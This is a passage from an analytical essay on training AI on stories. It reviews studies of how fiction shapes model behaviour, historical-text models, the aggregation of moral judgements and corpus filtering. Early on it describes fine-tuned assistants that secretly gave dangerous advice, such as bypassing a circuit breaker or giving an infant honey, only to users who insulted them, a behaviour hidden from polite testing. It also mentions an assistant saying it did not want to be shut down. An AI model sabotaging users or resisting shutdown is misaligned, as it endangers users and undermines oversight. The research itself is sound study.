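*Story Imprinting*, a paper from September 2026, tests behavior directly. The researchers had a language model write thousands of stories in which one person asks another for help with an ordinary task, such as planning a trip. In most of them, both people stay polite and the helper gives good advice. In the rest, the person asking suddenly becomes abusive, and the helper stays calm and friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

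The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on sets of 6,000 stories, including 0, 100 or 2,000 of these sabotage stories. In each training example, a user asked for a story and the assistant, the character that users normally talk to, wrote it. The training examples therefore showed the assistant writing about people who gave each other bad advice, but never giving bad advice to a user.

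Another model then played the user in conversations on twelve subjects that the stories hadn't covered, including insulin doses, mortgages and a circuit breaker that kept tripping. The user insulted the assistant once in half of the conversations and was polite throughout in the rest. In the circuit breaker example, the assistant gave careful advice at first, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the insult.

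The table shows how often the assistant gave harmful advice to rude users. Advice counts as severe if it is confidently harmful, often with reassurance that makes it sound responsible. The last column shows results from the same experiment with Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Sabotage stories among the 6,000 | GPT-4.1, harmful | GPT-4.1, severe | Kimi-K2.6, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
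| No fine-tuning at all | 0.3% | close to 0 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 0.9% | close to 0 | 5.0% |
| 100 (1.7%) | 16% | 9.1% | 18.6% |
| 2,000 (33.3%) | at least 27.5% | 27.5% | 59.9% |

The GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 sabotage stories never gave harmful advice to polite users, so a developer who tested it only with polite questions would have found nothing wrong.

Some of the harm may have a more innocent explanation, which is that the assistant takes an insult as a rejection of its advice and gives way. The researchers found Kimi doing this in some conversations, so they ran a stricter test in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one of its four scenarios, the user mentions an eight-month-old son while asking about pad thai. The user then insults the assistant for its dull writing and asks whether to sweeten the boy's oatmeal with banana or with honey, which can give infants botulism.

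On this test, GPT-4.1 trained on 2,000 sabotage stories recommended the dangerous option to rude users in 8.4% to 64.4% of its answers, depending on the scenario. With only 100 sabotage stories, the rate was near zero, so the 16% in the main test may overstate their effect on GPT-4.1. They did have some effect, because the rate in the main test was only 0.9% after training on harmless stories. Kimi trained on 100 sabotage stories recommended the dangerous option 3.2% to 21.5% of the time, but in a scenario about painkillers, Kimi trained only on harmless stories also did so 12.6% of the time.

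Riedl expected antiheroes to do little damage because they are a small minority. The saboteurs here were also a small minority, but they still had an effect. Only 100 of the 6,000 stories contained an insult, and the helper turned harmful in all 100. These stories probably had an effect because none of the other 5,900 showed a helper responding to abuse differently.

The same could happen with inherited bias. Suppose a corpus contains 6,000 stories about pharmacies, and a foreigner comes to the counter in only 100 of them. If the pharmacist is suspicious each time, the thousands of friendly encounters with locals may do nothing to correct the pattern. Groups that seldom appear in a culture's stories are most exposed to this. The experiment is also a limited guide to real fiction, where helpers respond to insults in many ways.

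The researchers kept the narration neutral, so the stories depict the sabotage without approving or condemning it. The assistant still picked up the behavior. The experiment did not compare these stories with ones in which someone exposes the saboteur, so we can't tell whether Riedl's other safeguard, that wrongdoers in fiction usually suffer for what they do, would have helped.

### A dislike that nobody mentions

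In a second experiment, half of the stories are about spreadsheets and half are about comforting someone, for example after the loss of a job. The helper always gives good advice and never mentions liking or disliking the task. Only the narration hints at how the helper feels about it. When a man asks a helper named Reese how to name a range of cells, Reese's fingers pause mid-keystroke before Reese answers "Absolutely" and explains it correctly. The researchers had two other models check every story and threw out any that stated a preference outright.

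They fine-tuned Kimi on 4,000 such stories and asked it to choose from pairs of tasks, one involving spreadsheets and the other emotional support. As a control, they also fine-tuned on stories with neutral narration.

| Fine-tuning | Chooses spreadsheets over emotional support | Chooses logic puzzles over comforting films and books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
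| Helpers seem to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helpers seem to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

None of the stories mention the tasks in the second column of results, so the model had picked up something broader than an attitude to spreadsheets. The effect also appeared with Latin and botany. Kimi chose Latin 81% of the time after stories in which helpers seemed to like Latin and dislike botany, and 22% of the time after stories with those preferences reversed. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, but neutral stories also turned it away from spreadsheets, so some of the shift came from fine-tuning on stories of any kind.

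Preferring one task to another is harmless, and the researchers measured only which task the model said it would choose, not whether it did the other one badly. But how the model picked up the preference matters for bias. Someone who screened these stories for what earlier sections looked at, which is what characters do, what they say and what happens to them, would find competent, courteous people. If contempt can pass from stories to models in the same way, a story about a pharmacist who serves every foreigner correctly but stiffens when one walks in could teach a model contempt for foreigners, even though nothing in the plot shows it. Nobody has shown this for contempt, but it would be worth testing.

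### The characters who count most

Some kinds of character in a training corpus influence the assistant more than others. The researchers gave two types of character different harmless quirks. When someone told them not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters started talking about crows. After training on 4,000 stories of each type, Kimi's assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. The helpful characters still had more influence when the researchers swapped the bees and crows.

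The researchers call this the *affinity effect*, meaning that the assistant takes on more from characters who resemble it. The effect was weaker when both characters were polite and differed only in role. In that case, the assistant adopted the helper's quirk about 30% of the time and the quirk of the person asking for help about 20% of the time.

The model still had the dismissive characters' quirk. When given a standing instruction to be dismissive, the assistant favoured the crows. Much the same happened in a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 that had only been through pretraining, so the effect doesn't depend on the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

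The most surprising result is that a helper's university affected how often the assistant picked up the helper's quirk. The researchers wrote stories with a blank for the university's name, on a branded cup or a diploma, for example, and filled it with either an elite name, such as Stanford or Harvard, or a less prestigious one, such as the University of Northern Iowa. The helpers were otherwise the same. The assistant picked up the elite helpers' quirk in 49.6% of conversations and the other helpers' quirk in 21.7%.

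University names also affected the model's moral opinions. In another set of stories, a character argues either for putting future generations first or for helping people alive today. When the characters from elite universities argued for future generations, GPT-4.1 favored future generations in 54.8% of its answers to open questions. That fell to 21.1% when those characters argued for people alive today, and was 27.5% when the universities were assigned at random.

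A second test, on choosing between charities, was less clear. After training on stories with randomly assigned universities, the model chose the future-focused charity 69.2% of the time, up from 16.3%. Having characters from elite universities argue for it added less than three percentage points, so training on the debate in any form affected the model's choices more than the universities did.

The affinity effect partly supports Riedl's case. He relied on protagonists being admirable, and decent characters do influence the model more than rude ones, whoever the protagonist is. But a courteous, well-educated doctor's prejudices could then affect a helpful assistant much more than a sneering villain's, which may have little effect, and such doctors are common in older novels. The model would therefore tend to pick up attitudes that respectable people held without embarrassment, which a reader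 looking for villains is most likely to miss.

### From synthetic stories to novels

These experiments differ greatly from training on literature. Language models wrote all the stories, which are 500 to 1,000 words long and have hardly any plot. Together, they repeat one trait hundreds or thousands of times. The university stories mention branded cups and similar objects five to eight times each, more often than a novelist would. Nearly all the results come from fine-tuning two models, whereas a developer's full corpus would dilute the stories with many other kinds of text. Some simple quirks survived when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat data, but the effect in the DeepSeek model was much weaker when the mixture resembled pretraining data.

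There is a little evidence from ordinary pretraining. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues (cited in *Story Imprinting*) estimated which documents had most influenced particular answers from a model. When an assistant said it didn't want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a person struggling to survive in the desert. This is one example, but here too a human character influenced an AI assistant's answer. Developers already expect stories to have some effect, since they now train models on stories written to improve the models' conduct.

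### Models that know only old books

Fine-tuning adds stories to a model already trained on modern text. Several groups have instead trained models from scratch on old text, so that the attitudes in the models' output should come from the past. The corpora include much besides fiction. Talkie, one of the largest of these models, was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930, including newspapers, patents and court decisions as well as books.

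In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had Talkie complete twelve sentences about contested moral questions, each with a verdict and a reason. It completed the sentence about marriage between people of different races with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It completed the one about spanking a child with "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse", though its verdicts on spanking varied between attempts.

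GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI, took the opposite side on ten of the twelve questions. The researchers chose questions that people dispute, so this result doesn't measure how much the two models differ on morality in general. GPT-5.5 also avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, before the researchers required it to choose.

Talkie's verdicts are not a reliable guide to what people thought in 1930 either. Eight of the questions came from old Gallup polls, and Talkie's usual verdict matched the majority on only five. The comparison is imperfect, because polling began only in the mid-1930s and some of the questions date from decades after Talkie's corpus. Still, the mismatch isn't surprising, because most people in 1930 published nothing. *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, an essay on the blog Res Obscura, found that the characters Talkie adopts were disproportionately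 physicians, journalists and gentlemen, many of them in London.

The 240 people in Yakura and colleagues' experiment still seem to have taken what the model said as evidence about the past. Among those who talked to Talkie, the rating of how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind and honest fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5 instead, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Like many writers of the period, Talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups as if it didn't apply to them, which some participants noticed.

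A model may also learn things from an old corpus that appear only with certain prompts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a stock figure of antisemitic writing, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic report and invented the statistics. It gave the province 700,000 foreign Jews but, three lines away, only 82,000 Jews in total. The larger model continued the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that" with a birth notice. These are single samples, but they show why a harmless answer to a neutral prompt is weak evidence that a model has not learned such biases.

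Modern values can also leak into a model trained on old texts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. The model still picked up some information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because the library's records dated some journals by their first issue, which let later issues into the training data. Luo and colleagues point out that a leaked social attitude is much harder to find than a wrong date for an event, because someone has to think of the right question and then judge the answer.

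Teaching a historical model to converse can also let modern influences in, since developers usually rely on modern models for this. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building every practice answer from the words of a pre-1913 source. If a historical model seems more tolerant than its period, researchers should therefore check for modern influences before concluding that the period was more tolerant than we thought.

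### Portraying 1930 or holding its values

A modern model can write a convincing speech for a segregationist, so expressing an old attitude doesn't show that a model holds it. Portraying a period also takes more than reproducing its best-known prejudices. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) remark in *Chronologic* that a model asked for a "Victorian" view will produce stilted references to propriety, although people in 1876 disagreed as much as people do now.

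Their test therefore specifies what kind of writer's view the model should give. One question is how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. An Indian nationalist historian wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced it themselves before Macaulay's memorandum, while a British government commission credited Macaulay in 1882. A model that portrays the period well should be able to give either answer, depending on whose view the question specifies.

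On this test, the models trained only on historical text did best at recognising authentic answers, measured by the probability they assigned to them, but modern commercial models did better at writing their own answers. An earlier paper, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), found that a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced the period's style better than a modern model, though its writing made less sense. We therefore can't infer whose values a model acts on from how well it portrays the past.

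A better test would give the model a decision to make and change only the role it plays. Suppose the value in question is that a married woman should not take a job if her husband can support her. The model has to hire a clerk, and the best-qualified applicant mentions in passing that she is married. The table shows the expected results.

| Instruction | A model that only portrays 1930 | A model that holds this value |
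|---|---|---|
| Decide as an employer in 1930 who believes this | Rejects her | Rejects her |
| Decide as an employer who thinks wives should be free to work | Hires her | Hires her, if it can play the part |
| Choose the best clerk (no role given) | Hires her | Rejects her |

Only the last row distinguishes the two models. The woman's qualifications matter because they give the model a reason to decide the other way. The prompt should mention her marriage only in passing, because the results from the Polish models show how much a prompt can bring out by naming the topic. Talkie gave its verdicts on marriage and spanking without being told to act as someone from 1930, which is some evidence that it would fail this test. But those sentences named the topic and asked for an opinion, and didn't require Talkie to make a decision.

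Even the last row depends on a model having one way of behaving when nobody assigns it a role. An assistant trained for conversation more or less has one, but a model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, and may write as a bigot after one opening and as a reformer after another. In *Story Imprinting*, however, a single instruction switched an assistant from bees to crows, so a developer would have to repeat the test for every character users are likely to meet.

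## When stories contradict each other

A language model can continue one opening in the voice of a bigot and another in the voice of a reformer because it learned from text written by both. Premise 4, that the values a learner recovers are coherent enough to guide action, depends on what happens when these writers disagree about the same case. Many stories that seem to contradict each other are about different cases, so such disagreements are less common than they appear.

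### Proverbs that give opposite advice

English speakers say both "haste makes waste" and "he who hesitates is lost". Scholars have remarked on such pairs since the early seventeenth century, and have also found them in Maori, Somali, Chinese and Yoruba. Yankah observes in *Do Proverbs Contradict?* that these pairs are a problem for anyone who reads proverbs as a record of a people's rules and ideals. Riedl and Harrison hoped to read stories in a similar way. Some earlier scholars suggested that opposed proverbs come from different social classes, and others that one expresses the community's ideal and the other the individual's selfish impulses. Yankah replies that the same person may use both.

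Yankah thinks proverbs contradict each other only when someone writes them down in a list. The Akan of Ghana say that the crab lost its head because of friendship, and also that antelopes walk in pairs so that one can blow a speck out of the other's eye. A speaker might quote the first to someone who makes friends too freely, and the second to someone whose solitary habits have caused trouble. Both proverbs apply only in some contexts, but speakers leave this unsaid because a qualified version, such as "haste sometimes makes waste", would no longer sound like a proverb.

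This is encouraging for Riedl's proposal, because stories supply the context that a list of proverbs leaves out. In one of Aesop's fables, a lion spares a mouse, which later frees him by gnawing through a net. In another, a farmer warms a frozen snake, and it bites him. A learner with both fables could work out that kindness to the helpless depends on whether they are dangerous. It would need more than two fables to be sure, since the lion and the farmer differ in other ways.

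But even in context, proverbs may not guide decisions. Yankah describes a man who was reluctant to accept some free but ugly utensils. A friend who already thought he should take them supported that opinion with the proverb "A worthless sponge is picked up in needy times." The Jabo of Liberia can even use the same proverb to praise or condemn the same behaviour. *The Wit of One, and the Wisdom of Many* maintains that the proper proverb always fits if someone has chosen it for the situation. An agent would therefore have to learn how to choose a proverb for each situation.

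### Morals that editors added

A story can also conflict with its own moral. In one of Aesop's fables, the tortoise is the only animal to stay away from Zeus's wedding. She explains that she likes her own home best, and Zeus angrily makes her carry it on her back forever. An essay in The Paris Review quotes a moral attached to the fable: many people prefer plain living at home to rich food at someone else's table. Zeus therefore punishes the tortoise for a preference that the moral presents as reasonable. A learner would conclude that one should accept invitations if it judged conduct by its results, but would see nothing wrong with staying at home if it trusted the moral. The essayist thinks the fable merely explains why tortoises have shells, and imagines an editor hunting for a moral because every other fable in the book had one.

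Editors often added such morals long after people first told the fables. Nobody collected the fables until about three centuries after Aesop's supposed lifetime. According to Literary Hub's *Simple Yet Profound*, a fable loses much of its effect when the teller has to point out the moral. In some ancient collections, the moral came first to help public speakers find a fable to suit their argument.

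The same fable can be given different morals. In one fable, a dog carrying meat across a river snaps at its reflection and loses the meat. The Roman writer Phaedrus condemns the dog's greed, concluding that people who go after others' property deserve to lose their own. Later editions criticise only its poor judgement in giving up something real for an illusion. A system trained on the morals attached to fables would learn the editors' views, which may differ from what the storytellers meant.

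### Two duties in one case

In Sophocles's play *Antigone*, Creon, the ruler of Thebes, forbids anyone to bury Polyneices, who died attacking the city. Polyneices's sister Antigone has a religious duty to bury him, which conflicts with her civic duty to obey Creon. She buries her brother, and Creon has her walled up alive.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* distinguishes a conflict of duties from a genuine dilemma. In Plato's example of a conflict, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone mad. He ought to return it, but protecting people from harm clearly matters more. In a genuine dilemma, neither duty outweighs the other. Philosophers disagree about whether Antigone faces one. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) notes that Creon's son Haemon and the prophet Tiresias both take her side, in effect treating her situation as terrible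 but not a dilemma.

A developer could not have found this conflict by checking Antigone's rules for consistency. The philosopher Ruth Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if people could always obey all of them in some possible world. By that definition Antigone's rules are consistent, because they conflict only once Creon forbids the burial, and she could obey both in a city whose ruler never forbade one.

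### Three traditions and one guest

A corpus drawn from several traditions contains further conflicts. For example, some peoples' tales reward tricksters and others punish them. A learner might try to resolve such conflicts by averaging, but this can make the problem worse.

Suppose a learner has stories from three invented traditions, Coast, Hill and River, about a host whose guest is running from pursuers. The stories bear on three propositions. P is that one must never lie, Q is that one must hide a guest from pursuers, and R is that hiding the guest requires a lie.

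| Tradition | P: never lie | Q: hide the guest | R: hiding requires a lie | What the host does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Hides the guest and refuses to answer questions |
| Hill | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Does not hide the guest |
| River | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Hides the guest and lies |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Cannot follow all three |

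Each tradition is consistent, and its hosts know what to do. But each proposition has the support of two of the three traditions, so a learner that adopts the majority view on each will accept all three propositions. It will then believe that it must hide the guest, that hiding the guest requires a lie, and that it must never lie. This contradiction comes from combining the traditions by majority view.

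Adding more stories in the same proportions would not resolve the contradiction, because the majorities would stay the same. They would also stay the same if the proportions were unequal, as long as each tradition supplied less than half of the stories. If one tradition supplied more than half, the contradiction would disappear, but only because that tradition would decide every vote.

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should buy it if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three vote against the purchase. Yet each condition is accepted by two of the three, so the majority views on the conditions imply that they should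 buy the guard. Similarly, a learner that extracted general principles from stories and reasoned from them could act in ways that every storyteller rejects.

### Why no formula removes the problem

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. They looked for a procedure that turns the judgements of individuals into judgements of the group and meets three conditions:

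1. *Universal domain.* It works for every possible combination of judgements, provided that each individual's judgements are rational.
2. *Anonymity.* It gives nobody's judgements special weight because of who that person is.
3. *Systematicity.* It treats all propositions alike, so the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition.

The group's judgements must also be rational, as each individual's are. The group must take a position on every proposition, never accept both a proposition and its negation, and accept whatever follows logically from what it has accepted. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet all these conditions if the group has to judge two independent propositions, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true.

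The proof for three people uses the same example, but replaces R with "not both P and Q", which plays the same part. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that whether the procedure accepts a proposition depends only on how many people accept it. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the procedure must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If it accepts none, it must accept "both P and Q" to take a position on that question. Yet it has not accepted P, which follows from "both P and Q".

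The theorem implies that any such procedure will fail on some combination of judgements, but it doesn't establish how often real traditions produce one. With an odd number of traditions, majority voting gives consistent results if the traditions can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, those that accept it are on one side and those that reject it are on the other. The majority then always agrees with the tradition in the middle. Traditions that differ only in how strict they are might fit this pattern. Coast, Hill and River don't, because whichever one is in the middle rejects a proposition that both of its neighbours accept.

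### What each way out costs

A developer who keeps the majority verdict on every proposition is left with a contradiction, and the agent's conduct will depend on which rule it happens to apply first. The developer could instead settle some propositions by majority and derive the rest from them. Starting with Q and R, the agent concludes that it may lie. Starting with P and R, it leaves the guest outside. Starting with P and Q, it concludes that hiding the guest requires no lie, which is a factual claim derived from two moral rules. List and Pettit point out that there is no independent way to tell which propositions should come first.

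Following *one tradition at a time* is consistent, but someone has to choose the tradition. This approach works better for an agent that serves a single community than for one that works for a River host with a Hill guest. It also doesn't resolve Antigone's conflict, because both of her duties come from the same tradition.

*Rules with exceptions* are more flexible. The philosopher Alan Donagan argued that moral rules hold absolutely once we include their unstated conditions. For example, the full rule might be never to lie except to protect a guest. But Coast and Hill storytellers would reject that exception, so a developer who included it would be siding with River. The developer would also have to foresee every exception, and lists of prohibitions fail for the same reason.

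Ranking the rules would avoid the need for a list, but W. D. Ross objected that no fixed order is credible. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but sometimes the harm is slight and the promise important. A ranking is also useless when a rule conflicts with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and her duty to protect her children applies equally to both.

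List and Pettit's theorem covers only yes-or-no judgements, so a learner could also *keep several verdicts with weights*. It would store the views of Coast, Hill and River whole and give each a weight of one third. Each set of views is consistent, so this avoids the contradictions that averaging creates. But the agent must still choose how to act when pursuers come for a guest. If it picked a tradition at random according to the weights, it might lie to protect one guest and leave the next outside. If it always followed the tradition with the largest weight, it would in effect adopt that tradition. The learner also needs a basis for setting the weights, and the number of stories in a corpus partly reflects what publishers chose to print.

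Finally, the agent could *leave the conflict open* by accepting only propositions with very wide support. With three propositions, requiring more than two thirds of the votes guarantees consistency. If all three pass, fewer than a third of the voters reject each one, so at least one voter accepts all three. Since that voter is consistent, the three propositions are too. In the example, each proposition has exactly two thirds, so the agent accepts none and asks a person what to do. This is sensible when there is time, but while the agent waits for an answer, it is refusing to speak to the pursuers, as a Coast host would. List and Pettit expect that a group that acted only on wide agreement would usually get nothing done.

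### How steady language models' verdicts are

Language models have learned from far more than three traditions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested whether models' moral verdicts stay the same when only the presentation of a case changes. The study used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. The table shows how often their verdicts changed.

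| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the model judged the same text again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| An added remark for or against the narrator | 10.8% |
| The point of view or style of narration | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions, placed in a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions or list of possible verdicts | 55.0% |

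Trivial edits therefore made no more difference than chance. The way someone told the story mattered much more, even though two people who checked 100 altered texts agreed that every one preserved the conflict. The 55% probably overstates the models' inconsistency, because when they had no list of verdicts to choose from, they often gave practical advice and blamed nobody, and another model then had to sort these answers into categories.

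In one post, a man tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea, and three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his final question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Some human readers might react the same way, since the new ending shows a different attitude.

Verdicts changed most often when the model had initially blamed nobody or everybody. About half of these verdicts changed across the altered texts, compared with 9% of verdicts that blamed the other party, though the paper also reports 30% for "nobody". The least stable verdicts therefore came from morally ambiguous cases, the kind that Frazier and colleagues dropped from their tests when annotators disagreed.

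Newer models seem fairly steady under rewording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each gave matching verdicts within at least nine of ten pairs of reworded cases. Ten pairs is very few, and the rewordings resemble the trivial edits that older models also handled well. When the researchers changed the people's demographic details, GPT-5.5's verdicts varied in two of ten cases, and in one when it reasoned before answering.

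Models can also contradict themselves when they are supposed to follow a single moral theory. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small models to respond to variations of the same scenario from the standpoint of utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics. They translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. Some of the differences may have been reasonable, because the variations introduced slightly different moral tensions.

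Models' verdicts also change with the language of the question. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 openly available models in six languages and found little sign that they follow one tradition at a time, for example by applying Chinese norms when asked in Chinese. Their verdicts differed considerably between languages but generally matched people's judgements best in English, even when those judgements came from Chinese sources. Their reasoning was mainly utilitarian in five of the six languages, and the values they associated with each language corresponded only loosely to those of its speakers.

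Training can make a model steadier without improving its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of a model's verdicts on difficult cases before training and 6.6% after. But when the model was given each side of a quarrel in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story, and so told both people they were right, in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. Without any training, four carefully chosen examples in the prompt reduced this rate to 26.8% and the share of verdicts changed by reordering to 2.1%. Randomly chosen examples also made the model less sensitive to the order of the options, but didn't stop it from siding with the narrator.

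### Conflict as part of what stories teach

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks conflict is part of what tragedies teach, rather than a defect to remove. In *Martha Nussbaum*, a television interview with Bill Moyers, she discusses Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, in which the gods hold back the Greek fleet until the king sacrifices his daughter. She thinks Agamemnon pretty clearly has to do it, but that making the right choice doesn't entitle him to think all is well. When he suggests that it may be for the best, the chorus calls him mad.

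Creon avoids conflict by recognising only the good of the city, so he sees no claims of family until his own son dies. Nussbaum sees a smaller version of this error in people who rank their obligations and then forget the lower ones. A parent may have to miss a child's school play for a meeting, but it is callous not to care about missing it because work came first.

Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, separates the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any of the options is free from serious wrongdoing. She argues that facing the tragic question helps people design a society in which choices with no such option arise less often. A training label that recorded only whether Antigone was right to bury her brother would contain an answer to the obvious question but not to the tragic one.

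Nussbaum's view fits well with *value pluralism*, which holds that there are several basic values, none of which reduces to another. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* discusses Thomas Nagel's argument that different sources of value cannot always be compared, so some conflicts between them may have no solution. If so, premise 4 could fail even for a learner that recovered a culture's values perfectly. A fully coherent result would suggest that the learner had lost something.

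An agent facing a moral dilemma must still act. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would rule out genuine dilemmas. One reason to want this is that a theory gives no guidance if it recommends two incompatible actions. Refusing to choose may be the worst option. If Sophie refuses, the guard will kill both children. People who deny that genuine dilemmas exist say that her duty is to save one child or the other, and that she does no wrong whichever she saves.

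People who believe genuine dilemmas exist point out that Sophie will feel guilty either way, and that we would think less of her if she didn't. Their opponents answer that regret doesn't require wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. The argument from guilt therefore doesn't settle whether genuine dilemmas exist.

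For an agent, the two sides are closer than they seem, since Nussbaum also thinks that Agamemnon has to choose. She adds that the claim he overrides still matters afterwards. An agent could act on some of this without having feelings. For example, Ross held that someone who breaks a minor promise to help a person in need should make it up to whoever they made the promise to.

A robot fetching an inhaler for a child who can't breathe should go straight to the pharmacy counter. It could also apologise to the people it passed and suggest that the pharmacist set up a way to serve emergencies first. A robot that had learned only the rule "wait your turn, except in an emergency" would have no reason to apologise or make the suggestion.

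## Selecting, labelling and rewriting the stories

Conflicts like Antigone's may be worth keeping in a corpus, but few developers would want to keep the antisemitic stereotype of a tavern-keeper that one model learned from old Polish texts, or a collection of picture books in which fathers never cook. Developers can leave such stories out, attach people's judgements to them, or rewrite them.

### Filtering by words

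Frazier and colleagues selected stories by hand, using only recent comic strips and deleting the racist and misogynistic plots from *Plotto*. Nobody can do this for billions of documents, so developers use automatic filters, which usually look for particular words or for text that resembles known abuse. For example, the developers of the language model Beam removed duplicates, sexual and similar material and sensitive personal data (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). These steps would not affect a picture book, and the developers left the detection of more specific harms for later.

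Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined four such filters on sentences from the web. Two were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and two were trained classifiers. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the sexual word list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It flagged 99% of those that mentioned Central Americans. One sentence that the filters would have removed merely calls a lesbian and a drag queen the most compelling characters in a story.

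Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged. That probably overstates how often the filters are wrong, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences that the automatic systems disagreed on. Still, a developer who used these filters to make a corpus less prejudiced would remove a lot of harmless writing about the people they wanted to protect.

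Word filters also miss most of the bias in stories. A filter that removes books containing slurs would keep a politely worded novel in which every servant is black and content. It would also remove *Huckleberry Finn*, including the chapter in which Huck protects Jim, because the narrator uses a racial slur more than two hundred times.

Some slant appears only across many stories. One tale about a prince who rescues a princess is harmless, but a collection is slanted if hundreds of its tales have princes do the rescuing. Zhou and colleagues' fairy tales have 2.07 male characters for every female one. A filter that removed offensive tales, and with them 5% of the characters of each sex, would leave that ratio unchanged. If it removed 5% of the male characters and 10% of the female ones, because its word list had more words for women's bodies, the ratio would rise to 2.19.

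Selecting stories by date or purpose avoids the need for word lists, but both methods have problems. Recent stories contain the biases of their time, such as the association of women's beauty with fair skin in new Bollywood films. Didactic stories show clearly which behaviour they approve of, but they teach whatever their authors wanted children to learn. The Grimms, for example, made the moral of Cinderella clearer in their revised version by having doves peck out the stepsisters' eyes.

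Developers also have a commercial reason to filter lightly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large and well-trained models benefit even from text that filters would normally reject as low-quality. The study is about filtering for quality rather than morals, but a developer who wants a capable model will be reluctant to discard much of the corpus for either reason.

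### What a model loses with the bad examples

A filter that removed every wicked act from a corpus would leave stories with no antagonists, and a model trained on them would have no examples of theft or of how people react to it. Several experiments suggest that this kind of filtering makes a model worse at recognising or resisting bad conduct.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small models on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at detecting toxic language, but they also produced more of it until the researchers intervened. The table shows how toxic the models' writing was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

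| Intervention after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% of the text from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

*Steering* means finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies toxic text and pushing the model away from that pattern as it generates text. Li and colleagues think this works better after training on 4chan because the model represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering disturbs less of what else it has learned. Strong steering still made the 4chan model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The advantage of adding 4chan text began to shrink once it made up more than 10% of the training data. The study measures abusive wording, and nobody has shown that its findings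 hold for prejudice expressed politely.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that filtering alone can backfire. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained one model on everything and another only on documents that scored 0. After they taught both models to refuse harmful requests, both did so almost every time. But after a little more fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model trained on everything complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the model trained only on safe documents complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The narrower corpus may also have hurt the model in other ways.

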